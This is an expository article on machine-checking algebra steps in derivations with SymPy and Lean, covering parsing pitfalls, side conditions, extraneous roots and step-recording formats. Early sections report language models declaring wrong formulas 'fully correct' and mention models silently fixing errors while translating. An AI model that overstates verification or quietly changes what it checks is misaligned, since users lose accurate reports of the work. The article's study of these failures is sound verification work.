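# Checking algebra steps in written derivations with computer algebra and proof assistants

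## What it means to check one step of algebra

A derivation is a chain of written lines in which each new line should follow from earlier ones. Each move from earlier lines to a new line is a step, and many steps are algebra, such as multiplying out a bracket, collecting terms, or dividing both sides of an equation by the same quantity. To check a derivation by machine, we take one step at a time, restate it as a claim that software can test, and run the test. The software is either a computer algebra system, which manipulates formulas exactly and keeps symbols as symbols, or a proof assistant, which checks proofs that someone has written in a formal language. People have used both for decades on their own mathematics, and now also use them to check algebra from language models, which produce pages of it in seconds.

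Here is a short derivation with a mistake in it:

```
(x + 3)² − (x − 1)²
  = x² + 6x + 9 − x² − 2x + 1
  = 4x + 10
```

The answer should be 8x + 8. Squaring x − 1 gives x² − 2x + 1, and the minus sign in front of the bracket applies to all three terms, so the second line should end in − x² + 2x − 1. The writer applied it only to the first term. Substituting x = 1 reveals the error, since the first line then equals 16 and the last line 14, but substituting x = 1/2 does not, because both lines equal 12 there. The second step is correct, since x² + 6x + 9 − x² − 2x + 1 does equal 4x + 10. Comparing only the final answer with the correct one shows that there is an error somewhere, while checking each step shows that it is in the first.

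### Why such slips survive reading

The faulty line differs from the correct one only in two signs, and the next line has the right form, a multiple of x plus a constant. Readers tend to follow the plan of a derivation and assume the routine algebra is correct.

Asking a language model to check a derivation helps less than one might hope. *The AI Research Assistant* (Bui-Thanh, 2026) describes an example in unusual detail. Bui-Thanh, an engineering professor, worked with ChatGPT and Claude in late 2025 on Hermite quadrature, which estimates an integral from the values of a function and its derivatives at the two endpoints. He first asked one of the models to verify a proof by his students. The reply was that the proof was "rigorous and correct", with compliments. He reports no error in that proof, but the sweeping answer made him suspicious, so he asked the model to go through the algebra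 again one manipulation at a time. This second check sped up his own review a good deal.

The next result went worse. The students had guessed a general formula for integrating by parts n times, and a model, asked to check it, tried the case n = 3 and found that the guess failed. Bui-Thanh then asked for the corrected formula. After a couple of minutes the model gave one it called "fully correct", but the boundary terms were missing factorials. When he asked it to verify the formula, it confidently declared the formula correct, and only explicit counterexamples changed its answer. Another model, given the same question, got the formula right. Missing factorials are hard to notice because the correct boundary terms contain divisors such as (j+1)!, which equals 1 when j = 0. A formula without that divisor still has its first term right and goes wrong only from the second.

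Later in the same project, a model produced a wrong closed form for one of the free parameters. It had compared its result for the previous parameter with known cases without being asked, but it did not do so for this one. When Bui-Thanh asked for the comparison, the model replied that the result was wrong. He traced the error to one coefficient, and the model's second attempt was correct. In both episodes, a calculation with a definite answer uncovered an error that a request for reassurance had not uncovered, or probably would not have.

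This is one expert's experience on one problem, using systems that have since been surpassed, and it gives no error rate. But the difficulty remained in the summer of 2026. In the blog post *human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard describes reading a model-written document and missing an error in its account of a standard construction. An AI system found the error and proved that the passage was wrong. When a colleague sent Buzzard another 12-page document in July, he refused to read it and asked for the whole argument in a form that a proof assistant could check. Fortune (2026), reporting on Buzzard's work, attributed part of the problem to incentives, because a model that bridges a gap with "plausible-sounding filler" has no reputation to lose by being wrong.

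### Computing an answer and checking a proof

SymPy is an open-source computer algebra system that Ondřej Čertík started in 2005. It is a library for the programming language Python, which makes it easy to call from other programs, and most of the systems in the later sections use it. Once the user has declared x as a symbol, one line tests the opening example:

```
expand((x + 3)**2 - (x - 1)**2 - (4*x + 10))
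```

The line subtracts the claimed result from the original expression and multiplies everything out. If the two were equal, the difference would be zero. SymPy returns `4*x - 2`, which is zero only at x = 1/2. This is a symbolic equivalence test, which usually works by trying to reduce the difference between two expressions to zero.

Lean is a proof assistant. Its creator, Leonardo de Moura, introduced it in 2013, and Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) credits much of its popularity among mathematicians to its large library of formalized work on which others can build. That library is Mathlib. In Lean one does not ask for the value of an expression. One states a claim and supplies a proof of it:

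```
example (x : ℝ) : (x + 3)^2 - (x - 1)^2 = 8*x + 8 := by ring
```

`(x : ℝ)` introduces x as an arbitrary real number, and the equation between the second colon and `:=` is the claim about it. The words `by ring` are an instruction for finding a proof. `ring` is a tactic, a command that builds part of a proof, and it handles identities that follow from the ordinary rules of addition and multiplication. According to its Mathlib documentation, it brings both sides to a standard form, constructs a proof that each side equals its standard form, and compares the two forms. With `4*x + 10` on the right, the tactic finds no proof and Lean reports an error.

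The two tools differ in what the user has to trust, though they look interchangeable on an example this small. A SymPy user has to trust its code, because a bug in a simplification routine would produce a wrong answer without any warning. Some of its functions are also acknowledged to offer less than proof. Aaron Meurer, a SymPy developer, explains in a mailing-list thread, *Mathematical equality of objects or expression in SymPy*, that the library's `equals` method can wrongly return True, because it relies on numerical tests at random points and agreement at some points does not prove two expressions equal.

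In Lean, a tactic produces a complete formal proof, and the kernel, a small program that only checks such proofs, then verifies it. Tactics can be long and clever, and bugs in them still do not threaten the soundness of the system, as the Lean reference manual explains. Other proof assistants have the same design. The Rocq manual calls it the de Bruijn criterion, which says that the trusted code should be small and well delimited, however complex the rest becomes.

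Even a small kernel can have bugs. In July 2026 Lean's developers fixed two kernel faults within a week, either of which could have let the kernel accept a false theorem. Patrick Hulin found the first with the help of the model GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Lean's release notes of 22 July 2026. Ramana Kumar found the second, which was more serious. According to the release notes of 28 July 2026, an attacker could exploit it even under the strictest recommended checking procedure. Both faults required a program written to deceive the kernel, so ordinary algebra such as expanding brackets will not trigger them. But the manual's chapter on validating proofs puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as deliberately misleading ones, so a system that runs Lean code straight from a model has some reason to keep Lean up to date.

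Before a computer algebra system or proof assistant can check a written step, someone has to translate it into code, and increasingly a language model does this. Automatic translation from natural language into a formal language is called autoformalization. *Lecture 6 — Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* (2026), from a university course, separates translating statements from producing machine-checkable proofs. A proof assistant's kernel checks only the proofs, so it can guarantee that a formal statement has a proof but not that the statement means what the mathematician meant. If a model translating the opening derivation corrects the slip to 8x + 8 without flagging the change, Lean will accept the corrected step because it is true, and the error in the written derivation will go undetected.

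### Three verdicts and two kinds of mistake

A check can confirm a step, refute it, or leave it undecided. The SymPy line above refutes the claim that the opening expression equals 4x + 10, because it leaves a polynomial that is clearly not zero everywhere. The Lean line confirms that the expression equals 8x + 8. SymPy's *Development Tips* describe a function that allows for the undecided case, returning False when an expression is not zero and None when the result is undecided.

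A checker can fail to confirm a step that is correct. For example, Lean's `ring` tactic fails on the identity sin²x + cos²x = 1 because it treats sin x and cos x as two unrelated unknowns, and the claim is false for unrelated unknowns. `ring` is the wrong tactic here, since Mathlib already has the identity as a named lemma. Failure of `ring` therefore never refutes a step by itself. To refute the slip in the opening derivation inside Lean, one would have to prove that the claimed equality is false, for instance by evaluating both sides at x = 1.

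The check on replacing √(t²) with t fails for a different reason. *SymPy* (2016), the system's reference paper, explains that SymPy treats every symbol as a complex number unless told otherwise. It therefore leaves the square root unchanged. If t is a length, the step is correct, and SymPy makes the simplification once the user declares t positive. The written derivation relied on a side condition, a requirement under which the step is valid, that had not been given to SymPy. A cruder test that substitutes numbers for t could wrongly reject the step, because at t = −1 the two sides are 1 and −1.

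Sometimes software can't settle a question because the answer is unknown. For example, SymPy returns `None` when asked whether π + e is irrational, which no one has proved or disproved. Far more often, the software has run out of time or lacks a suitable method.

A checker can make two kinds of error. A false acceptance is a wrong step that the check confirms. Testing the opening derivation only at x = 1/2 would produce one, and so would the translation that repaired the slip. A false rejection is a correct step that the check refutes, as with t = −1, or that somebody treats as wrong because the check did not confirm it. The second kind of false rejection comes from a decision about how to treat undecided steps, not from the mathematics or the software. Any system that reports only "pass" and "fail" has made that decision, even if its designers never considered it. The decision affects more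 steps when coverage, the share of steps on which a check reaches a verdict, is low.

### Who uses the verdicts

The most obvious users are people reviewing what a language model has written. Bui-Thanh recommends using language models to explore strategies and set up the problem, and computer algebra to verify the work where it can. These reviewers can tolerate an undecided step because they can work it out by hand.

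When a claim is explicit enough, machine checking can settle even a famous question quickly. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which he had found with the model Fable. The conjecture held that a map given by polynomials must have a polynomial inverse if its Jacobian determinant, a certain combination of its partial derivatives, is a nonzero constant. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* (2026) reproduces the map, three polynomials in x, y and z that fit on a few lines. Checking the counterexample takes only two calculations. Expanding the determinant gives −2, and substitution shows that the points (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) both go to (−1/4, 0, 0), so the map has no inverse. An essay on Schneier on Security, *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics*, calls the checking "quick and straightforward"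 and says the difficulty was in finding the example. Most derivations are harder to check because they contain many steps, only some of which are equations.

Programs also use step checkers. A language-model critic, which is a model that reads a solution and judges its steps, can use SymPy or Lean to check the algebraic steps instead of relying on its own reading. In best-of-N selection, a system samples N solutions to the same problem and keeps the one that a checker scores highest. An occasional false rejection does limited harm there because another correct solution may remain, but a systematic bias is a bigger problem. If undecided steps lower the score, the system will favor solutions whose steps the software can decide.

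Verdicts can also be used to train a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution rather than only the final answer. Training one takes a large number of steps labelled right or wrong. Human labelling is slow and expensive, so machine verdicts are an attractive substitute, but the model will also learn the checker's mistakes. For example, if undecided steps are labelled wrong and many of them involve trigonometry, the model may learn to give correct trigonometric steps low scores.

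Software can also generate derivations. Meadows, Valentino and Freitas (2025), in *Controlling Equational Reasoning in Large Language Models with Prompt Interventions*, built about 30,000 pairs of prompts and derivations this way. Their program starts from a premise, picks an operation such as differentiation or addition, applies it to an earlier equation with computer algebra, and records the result as the next line. Each line is therefore correct as long as the algebra engine is. They used the data to train small models and to test them against GPT-4, now an older system. The small models scored higher on standard measures of textual similarity to the reference derivation, but those scores conflicted strongly with human evaluation of 750 derivations and with a separate automatic search for typical errors. This conflict is unsurprising, because a sign error can change one character and leave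 the rest of the line identical to the reference.

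## Turning a written step into a claim a machine can test

The program that Meadows and colleagues used selected each operation itself, so it could record the operation behind every line. Derivations written by people or language models rarely include such a record. Before SymPy or Lean can test anything, someone has to find where each step begins and ends, pick out the steps that make algebraic claims, identify the writer's unstated assumptions, and state the claim in each new line.

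### Cutting the text into steps

The crudest rule for splitting a written solution into steps is to cut at every full stop. *SMART* (2025), a benchmark that tests whether language models can detect deleted, inserted or duplicated sentences in worked solutions, defines a sentence as "a segment delimited by a period". Applied literally, this definition splits "The area is 2.5 × 1.2 = 3.0 m²." into "The area is 2", "5 × 1", "2 = 3" and "0 m²". The fragment "2 = 3" is a well-formed but false equation, so a checker would report an error in a correct calculation. Requiring a space after the full stop protects decimals, but abbreviations such as "Eq. 4" still cause wrong cuts.

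Most published work splits text into steps at blank lines, according to *Reasoning Jury* (2026). That system also requires the text before the blank line to end in a full stop, question mark or exclamation mark, which makes the rule more robust on algebra that runs over several displayed lines. *ReasoningFlow* (2026), which maps the structure of model-written reasoning, forbids splitting a single block of LaTeX, the typesetting language in which most mathematics is written. It also keeps an equation together with the phrase that explains its symbols. An algebra checker should copy the rule about symbols, since it will need information such as "where m is the mass". But it has to split LaTeX blocks, because one block of aligned equations may hold a dozen steps, and even a chain such as a = b = c contains two claims, a = b and b = c.

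A language model can choose where to cut the text more sensibly than a fixed rule can. *The Signal is in the Steps* (2025) first tried splitting by sentence, then used GLM-4.5-Air with instructions to keep the original wording. *Reasoning Jury* rejected that approach because a model cuts differently from run to run and may alter the text as it copies it. The second problem matters more for checking algebra, since a model can correct a mistake unnoticed while copying, just as it can while translating. In *Diverse Alternative Reasoning Traces for Hard Math Problems* (2026), a program cuts the text at punctuation and line breaks, and the model only decides which cuts are real boundaries, so it never rewrites the text.

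### Finding the algebra and what it rests on

Some equations in a written derivation are definitions ("let u = x + 1") or assumptions ("suppose x = 0") rather than claims, and these can't be wrong in the way a step can. An algebraic claim can also be written mostly in words, as in "dividing by x leaves only x = 1".

*Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (2026) takes the narrowest approach. It searches a solution for arithmetic of the form A ∘ B = C, where ∘ is one of the four basic operations, evaluates the left side with SymPy and compares the result with C. A solution passes if at least 80% of the expressions found are right, so one error is allowed among five expressions but not among four. Most solutions with correct answers contained at least one such expression, and the average was about three to five. Text the program cannot parse passes automatically,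 so the method misses errors but seldom rejects good work. Broader search patterns found about 15% more expressions and hardly changed the final accuracy.

A step containing symbols usually depends on earlier lines. In *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025) define a step's premises as a minimal set of earlier steps sufficient to verify it. They used language models to find these sets. On solutions to competition problems, Llama 3.1 70B found 97% of the true premises, but about three in ten of the lines it selected were unnecessary. The much smaller Qwen 2.5 7B found only 60%. Language models' accuracy at identifying errors rose by 6 to 16 percentage points when they checked each step against its premises alone.

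Part of that gain probably came from giving the model fewer distractions, which don't affect a computer algebra system. The usual problem for symbolic software is a missing premise, which makes a valid step look unsupported. An extra premise is harmless unless it conflicts with another. If a solution considers "Case 1: x = 2" and "Case 2: x = 3" and the checker takes both as premises, it can prove any claim from them.

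Mukherjee and colleagues also distinguish a faulty step from an accumulation error, which is a valid step built on a faulty one. The step to 4x + 10 in the opening derivation was an accumulation error. "Confirmed" should therefore mean that the new line follows from the lines listed, with a separate note on whether those lines are sound.

The kind of object each symbol stands for is a premise too, and writers almost never repeat it. Adding 2 to both sides of a = b is fine for numbers, but Physics Derivation Graph (2023), a blog about a project to make physics derivations machine-readable, points out that it is invalid if a is a matrix. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) requires its verifier to write out every premise a step relies on, exactly as the step uses it, with a proof or a precise source. Every sentence in the original proof that has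 mathematical content must appear word for word in the record of some step, and the verifier may not pass a step by substituting a different argument for the written one.

### Reading the formula

LaTeX describes how a formula looks, which often leaves its meaning ambiguous. In a mailing-list thread started by Royik (2021), *How to parse f(x) as a Function?*, SymPy's Aaron Meurer notes that x(y + z) could be a product or a function applied to y + z, and that the notation alone doesn't determine which. Royik had turned on an option that lets SymPy read input with omitted multiplication signs, such as "2 sin 3x", and SymPy had read f(x) as f times x. Under that reading, f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y) is the distributive law, so SymPy would confirm it even though it is false for most functions.

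SymPy's *Parsing*, the manual page on converting text to formulas, describes other ways a formula can be misread. If two of the reading options are in the wrong order, sin 2x becomes x·sin(2). The default LaTeX reader, which SymPy still labels experimental, converts the incomplete string "x -" to x without a warning. So if a long expression wraps just after a minus sign and the splitting rule cuts at the line break, the checker tests a shorter formula than the one on the page. In an older copy of SymPy's tests for this reader, π becomes an ordinary unknown, so sin π = 0 would fail, and log x becomes the base-10 logarithm, so its correct derivative, 1/x, would look wrong.

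A newer reader reports an error for "x -" and can flag f(x) as ambiguous, but it does not yet handle matrices. Channappanavar, in *Lark-based LaTeX parser*, reported that it read `\left`, which only sizes a bracket, as the sign ≤, because the command for ≤ is `\le`. The manual warns that SymPy's plain-text reader executes its input as Python code, which is a reason not to give it raw model output.

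Scripts that grade final answers have the same problems. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes one that dropped the exponent when it parsed a². *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) reports a SymPy comparison that failed to match −4ni with −4in, because one answer had the imaginary unit in upright type and the letters in a different order.

A simple safeguard is to print the parsed formula in ordinary notation beside the original. STACK, an online system that marks students' mathematics, does this as the student types. It also treats unreadable input as "invalid" rather than "wrong", so students don't lose marks for a missing bracket. A derivation checker can similarly mark steps it cannot read as undecided.

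### What kind of claim it is

Once the formula is legible, the checker still needs to know which test to run. The table lists the common cases.

| Claim | Example | What has to hold |
|---|---|---|
| Identity between expressions | (x + 3)² = x² + 6x + 9 | Both sides agree for every allowed value of the symbols |
| Equivalence of equations | 2x = 6, so x = 3, and conversely | Both equations have the same solutions |
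| One-way implication | x = 3, so x² = 9 | Every solution of the earlier line solves the later one |
| Inequality | x > 2, so x² > 4 | No allowed value makes the earlier line true and the later one false |
| Computed value | 7/15 ≈ 0.4667 | The exact value lies within the stated rounding |
| Substitution | y = 1/x + 5z with x = z³ gives y = 1/z³ + 5z | Replacing the symbol everywhere produces the new line, up to an identity |

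*Symbolic Math Verify*, a small package built on SymPy, is the source of the substitution example. It has separate functions for checking equivalent equations, substitutions and computed values. According to its notes, True means proven, while False covers "wrong, invalid, ambiguous, or not proven", so a user who gets False cannot tell whether the step was refuted or left undecided.

Choosing the wrong row produces wrong verdicts even when the software works correctly. *Beyond Theorem Proving* (2025) tested a method that judges answers by formal proof and found that it rejected 0.4667 as a value for 7/15. The two numbers are not exactly equal, but the writer was rounding. Rounding to four decimals allows an error of up to 0.00005, and the error here is about 0.00003. The same method also failed to recognise x²/3 + y²/4 − 1 = 0 and x²/3 + y²/4 = 1 as equivalent. In that case the claim was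 the right kind, but the proof automation was too weak.

### Why equations need a different test

The step from 2x = 6 to x = 3 is correct because the two equations have the same solution, even though 2x and x are different expressions, as are 2x − 6 and x − 3. A test that compares expressions could accept this step by allowing a constant factor, since 2x − 6 is twice x − 3, but it would still reject other correct steps. Sangwin (2019), in *Reasoning by equivalence*, gives the pair |x − 1/2| + |x + 1/2| − 2 = 0 and |x| − 1 = 0, which both have exactly the solutions 1 and −1. The left sides are 2 and 1 at x = 2, but both are −1 at x = 0, so neither is a constant multiple of the other.

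The number system is also part of the claim. Over the real numbers, x⁴ − 9 = 0 and x² − 3 = 0 have the same two solutions, but over the complex numbers the first equation has two more.

Doing the same thing to both sides of an equation always leads from a true line to a true line. Whether one can go back depends on the operation. Sangwin states the condition exactly: the step preserves the solutions if the function applied to both sides is injective, which means that it never sends two different inputs to the same output. Adding 5 is injective. Squaring is not, because 2 and −2 have the same square. Here is what that does to a short solution:

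```
√(x + 6) = x
x + 6 = x²                square both sides
x² − x − 6 = 0            collect terms
(x − 3)(x + 2) = 0        factor
x = 3 or x = −2
```

Every line follows from the one before, so the chain proves only that any solution must be 3 or −2. At x = −2, the left side of the original equation is √4 = 2 and the right side is −2, so only 3 is a solution. Squaring introduced −2 as an extraneous root.

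A checker that tests only one-way implication passes all four steps, while one that tests equivalence flags the squaring. That warning is correct if the writer concluded that the solutions are 3 and −2, but it is a false rejection of a complete solution if the writer then tried both values and kept only 3. So the checker needs to test the closing statement "the solutions are …" separately, by substituting each listed value into the original equation. Alternatively, it can make the squaring step an equivalence by attaching the condition x ≥ 0, which the original line implies because a square root is never negative.

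Checking where the formulas are defined would not have caught the problem, since √(x + 6) is defined at −2. Sangwin gave 175 of his engineering students a similar equation on paper, √(3x + 4) = 2 + √(x + 2). Squaring twice gives 7 and −1, but only 7 satisfies the original equation. Of the 85 students who squared twice and reached both values, 24 checked them against the original.

A substitution can also turn a false identity into a true one. Substituting x = t² can remove square roots from an identity in x, but t² is never negative, so the new identity covers only x ≥ 0. For example, x = |x| is false for negative x, but t² = |t²| is always true. Proving the new identity proves the original only if the replacement can take every value that x could.

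### Lost roots and side conditions

Division can do the opposite of squaring and remove solutions. Dividing x(x − 1) = 0 by x gives x − 1 = 0, hence x = 1, and the solution x = 0 has disappeared. An implication test from the first line to the second catches this, because 0 satisfies the first and not the second. Sometimes the lost root is the only one. In an old textbook puzzle that Sangwin reuses, the equation (x + 5)/(x − 7) − 5 = (4x − 40)/(13 − x) simplifies to

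```
(4x − 40)/(7 − x) = (4x − 40)/(13 − x)
```

x = 10 solves the equation, but cancelling 4x − 40 loses this solution because 4x − 40 is zero there. The cancellation leaves 7 − x = 13 − x, and so 7 = 13, which makes the equation seem to have no solution.

Most trouble of this kind comes from a handful of moves:

| Move | Valid when | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Divide both sides by d, or cancel d | d ≠ 0 | Solutions with d = 0 disappear |
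| Multiply an inequality by m | m > 0; if m < 0 the sign must flip | 1/x < 1 becomes 1 < x, and every negative solution disappears |
| Square both sides and keep the same solutions | Both sides ≥ 0 | Extraneous roots appear |
| √(ab) = √a·√b | a ≥ 0 and b ≥ 0 | a = b = −1 gives 1 = −1 |
| ln(ab) = ln a + ln b | a > 0 and b > 0 | ln(x²) = 2 ln x fails for negative x |

The condition has to travel with the claim, since the software will not supply it. A usable record of the division step might look like this:

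```
from:       x(x − 1) = 0
to:         x − 1 = 0
move:       divide both sides by x
symbols:    x is a real number
relation:   equivalence
requires:   x ≠ 0
status:     not established by any earlier line
```

The status line matters most. If the writer had stated earlier that x is a length greater than zero, the step would be sound. Without that condition, they have to treat x = 0 separately, and the checker should not report the step as confirmed until they do.

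### What two checkers for students did about it

Michael Beeson, a mathematician and computer scientist, built this bookkeeping into Mathpert (later MathXpert), a program released in 1997. Students solve problems by choosing operations from a menu. They cannot replace ln(x + y) with ln x + ln y, because the menu does not offer that step. But a correct operation can still be misused. In his paper *MathXpert*, Beeson describes starting from b = 0 and dividing both sides by b. Most other computer algebra systems simplified b/b to 1 and 0/b to 0, giving 1 = 0. SymPy also simplifies b/b to 1 without a warning.

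In Beeson (2014), *Mixing Computations and Proofs*, each line of a calculation has an unwritten list of assumptions in force at that point. When the student picks an operation with a side condition, the program tries to infer the condition from the list. If that fails, it tries to refute the condition and, if it succeeds, blocks the operation. If it can do neither, it adds the condition to the list and continues. Solving ax = 1 for x therefore gives x = 1/a and adds the assumption a ≠ 0 to the list.

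Recording the assumption that a divisor is nonzero is sensible when the divisor is a fixed parameter, but much less so when it contains the unknown. If we divide x(x − 1) = 0 by x and record x ≠ 0, we lose the solution x = 0 and keep only x = 1. Beeson says this looks wrong but is technically right under the assumption. MathXpert warns the user in such cases. A checker of written derivations has to be stricter, because the writer never stated the assumption and the reader will not see it.

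Some conditions must be rewritten before they can go on the list. Finding the derivative of √x from its definition involves replacing (√(x + h))² with x + h, which requires x + h ≥ 0. But h exists only inside the limit, so an assumption about h would be meaningless outside it. MathXpert instead records x > 0, which is exactly when the condition holds for all sufficiently small h. Other conditions are easy to overlook. Beeson notes that many systems give zero for the integral of 1/x from −1 to 1, which is undefined, because they subtract endpoint values without checking that the function is continuous on the interval.

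STACK checks how each line relates to the next, not which operation the student used. Sangwin defines a correct argument as a list of lines that are all equivalent. STACK's documentation, *The mathematics of equivalence reasoning*, lists separate symbols for lines with the same solutions, lines with the same roots apart from repetition, and lines where one solution set contains the other. Teachers can choose to work over all real numbers or only positive ones, and the software displays each line's natural domain, such as x ≥ −4/3, so students don't have to enter it.

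This freedom suits the way people write. When Sangwin tried the √(3x + 4) problem in a first-year course, about 477 students gave valid attempts. They produced 387 different valid answers, only 15 of which came up more than once, so comparing lines against a stored model solution would not have worked. In one attempt he shows, STACK flagged the two squarings and the last line, where the student went from "x = 7 or x = −1" to "x = 7". Comparing neighbouring lines can't justify that last step, because it follows only when the original equation is included among the premises.

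Ignoring the operation has other costs. A student may jump from the question straight to the answer, and 33 did, because STACK has no notion of step size. Equivalent lines can also conceal nonsense, as in Sangwin's example:

```
x² − 6x + 9 = 0
(x − 5)(x − 1) = −2 × 2
x − 5 = −2 or x − 1 = 2
x = 3
```

Each line has 3 as its only solution, so the argument passes, even though there is no justification for matching the factors on the left with those on the right. Sangwin remarks that good nonsense of this kind is surprisingly hard to find, at least in school algebra. The scope is also modest. STACK's *Reasoning by equivalence* describes support for single-variable polynomials, very simple inequalities and simple simultaneous equations, but no general support for logarithms or trigonometry.

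### Two formats for recording steps

A checker for language-model solutions needs a format into which a model can translate ordinary prose, because it cannot rely on menus or a student's careful typing. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (Zhou and Zhang, 2025) introduces one called SimpleMath. It is part of their system MATH-VF, which judged more than nine in ten solutions correctly in the paper's main test. SimpleMath extends first-order logic, the standard language of "for all", "and" and "implies", with mathematical constants and shorthand for constructs such as functions defined by cases. Every statement is labelled as a fact, assumption, theorem, definition or conclusion. Assumptions hold only within a marked stretch of the argument, so the value assumed for x in one case does not carry over to another.

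Each conclusion becomes a judgement, written context ⊢ conclusion, where the context contains only the statements the conclusion depends on. In almost all of the translated solutions, no conclusion needed more than four. Checking such a solution with 40 statements takes at most 160 statements of input, compared with 820 if each check includes every statement up to that point. A model then decides each judgement with help from SymPy and from Z3, a solver that searches for values satisfying a set of conditions. Unlike Lean, the format tolerates gaps between premises and conclusion. The translation may also contain syntax errors, which make the tool calls fail.

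In one judgement that Zhou and Zhang print in full, the context defines f(x) as 3ˣx² − 3ˣy − 3ˣ + x² − y − 1, and the conclusion is that f(x) < 0 implies x² < y. The printed factorisation is (3ˣ + 1)(x² − y + 1), but the second factor should be x² − y − 1. Since 3ˣ + 1 is positive, the model uses Z3 to check whether x² − y + 1 < 0 and x² ≥ y can both hold. Z3 correctly finds that they cannot, and the verdict is True. The conclusion is false, however, since at x = 0 and y = 0, f(x) is −2 but x² < y fails. SymPy factors the original expression correctly, so the sign presumably changed when a person or a model copied the formula. The context also never says what y is, and the model specified that it was a real number only when it called the solver.

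The Physics Derivation Graph requires more detail from the person entering the derivation, which leaves less to interpretation. In its user documentation, a step consists of input expressions, a named inference rule, an output expression, and, where necessary, a "feed", the extra quantity that the rule uses. For example, adding 2 to both sides of a = b uses the rule "add X to both sides" with the feed 2. Symbols have numerical identifiers, which distinguish the c for the speed of light from the c in a quadratic equation. The project accepts a rule only if a computer algebra system can validate it, and mainly aims to catch simple mistakes such as dropped terms and lost minus signs.

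Checking a step is almost mechanical once the step names the algebraic rule it uses. Physics Derivation Graph's *a single step fully verified using SymPy and Lean* (2025) takes T = 1/f, which relates the period of an oscillation to its frequency, and multiplies both sides by f to get fT = 1. One short function checks every step that uses this rule. It multiplies each old side by the "feed" (here, f), subtracts the corresponding new side, and returns "valid" if SymPy reduces both differences to zero. Separate data record that T is real and has the dimension of time, so software can also check the units.

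The function doesn't check whether the feed could be zero or undefined. Given x(x − 1) = 0 and the feed 1/x, it returns "valid" for x − 1 = 0, even though this step loses the root x = 0. The Lean version of the period example does include the condition, as an explicit hypothesis that the frequency is not zero. The documentation also says that an inference rule can always be undone and lists powers and roots among its examples, but this is false for squaring √(x + 6) = x, which adds an extraneous root. The format doesn't remove the translation problem either, because the project represents expressions in LaTeX, SymPy and Lean, and according to its README, people check by hand whether the three agree.

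## Testing whether two expressions are equal with SymPy

Many claims in a derivation come down to whether two expressions are equal. An identity already has that form, and "multiply both sides by f" gives two such claims, one for each side. To test one with SymPy, we read both sides as formulas, declare what kind of number each symbol stands for, subtract, and reduce the difference. For the corrected version of the opening example, that looks like this:

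```
from sympy import symbols, parse_expr, expand

x = symbols('x', real=True)
old = parse_expr('(x + 3)**2 - (x - 1)**2', {'x': x})
new = parse_expr('8*x + 8', {'x': x})
expand(old - new)     # 0
```

The `{'x': x}` links the letter in the text to the declared symbol. Without it, `parse_expr` creates a new x with no assumptions, and SymPy treats symbols with the same name but different assumptions as different symbols. The *Best Practices* page of SymPy's documentation shows the sum of two such symbols printing as `z + z`. If only one side of a step uses the declared symbol, x − x does not cancel, and the checker rejects a correct step while displaying two formulas that look identical. The same mix-up can also make the checker accept a wrong step. If the user has declared z positive, SymPy gives 0 for the derivative of the string `'z**2'` with respect to z, because the z in the string is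 a different symbol and counts as a constant. The checker would then accept a written step claiming that this derivative is zero.

Decimals also need care because SymPy computes exactly with fractions but stores 0.7 as a floating-point number whose exact value is 3152519739159347/4503599627370496. Rounding can then leave a tiny nonzero number where the result should be zero. For example, SymPy gives sin π as about 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ when it uses Python's approximation to π. If the writer meant 0.7 exactly, the translation should use the fraction 7/10.

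### Which function to call

SymPy offers several ways to compare two expressions, and they answer different questions:

```
(x + 1)**2 == x**2 + 2*x + 1                    # False
expand((x + 1)**2 - (x**2 + 2*x + 1))           # 0
cancel(1/(x - 1) - 1/(x + 1) - 2/(x**2 - 1))    # 0
simplify(sin(2*x) - 2*sin(x)*cos(x))            # 0
(cos(x)**2 - sin(x)**2).equals(cos(2*x))        # True
```

All five lines test true identities, but the first returns `False`. SymPy's *Gotchas* explains that `==` compares the structure of two expressions, and a power of a sum has a different structure from a sum of three terms. A script that treated this `False` as a refutation would reject most correct algebra, because algebra steps usually change the form of an expression.

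`expand` multiplies out and collects terms. It does not combine fractions, so it would leave the difference in the third line unchanged. `cancel` puts everything over a common denominator and removes common factors. `simplify` tries many methods and keeps the result that scores as simplest. *Best Practices* recommends it for interactive work but not for programs, because it can be slow and guarantees nothing about the form of its output. A more specific command is often available. For the double-angle formula above, SymPy's *Gotchas and Pitfalls* also gives `expand` with the option `trig=True`.

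`equals` returns True or False, or None if it can't decide. The tutorial describes it as a test at random points, and Meurer assumed the same when he warned that it can wrongly return True. But Chris Smith, another SymPy developer, replied in the same thread that it is intended never to return True in a doubtful case, and Meurer then said he might have misremembered.

The source code of an older SymPy release supports Smith. The method first simplifies the difference and returns True if the result is zero. If not, it substitutes 0 for every symbol, then 1, then random real and complex numbers. If two of the resulting values differ, the difference is not constant, so it cannot be zero everywhere, and the method returns False. If the values agree, the method looks for a proof and returns None if it finds none.

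| Test | Result of 0 or True | Any other result |
|---|---|---|
| `==` | Same structure, so equal | Shows nothing |
| `expand` | Equal | Refutes if the difference is a polynomial with rational coefficients |
| `cancel` | Equal wherever both sides are defined | Refutes if the difference is a quotient of such polynomials |
| `simplify` | Equal, under the declared assumptions | Shows nothing by itself |
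| `equals` | Equal, under the declared assumptions | False refutes, None leaves the step undecided |

### Where the answer is final

For polynomials, the test always gives a correct answer if the software works. Once we have multiplied out a polynomial and collected its terms, it is zero everywhere only if no terms remain. In one variable, this is because a nonzero polynomial of degree d has at most d roots, so it can't be zero at infinitely many numbers. The expanded form is called a normal form, which means that zero can be written in it in only one way. So the claim is true if `expand` returns 0 and false if it returns anything else, such as the 4x − 2 from the opening example.

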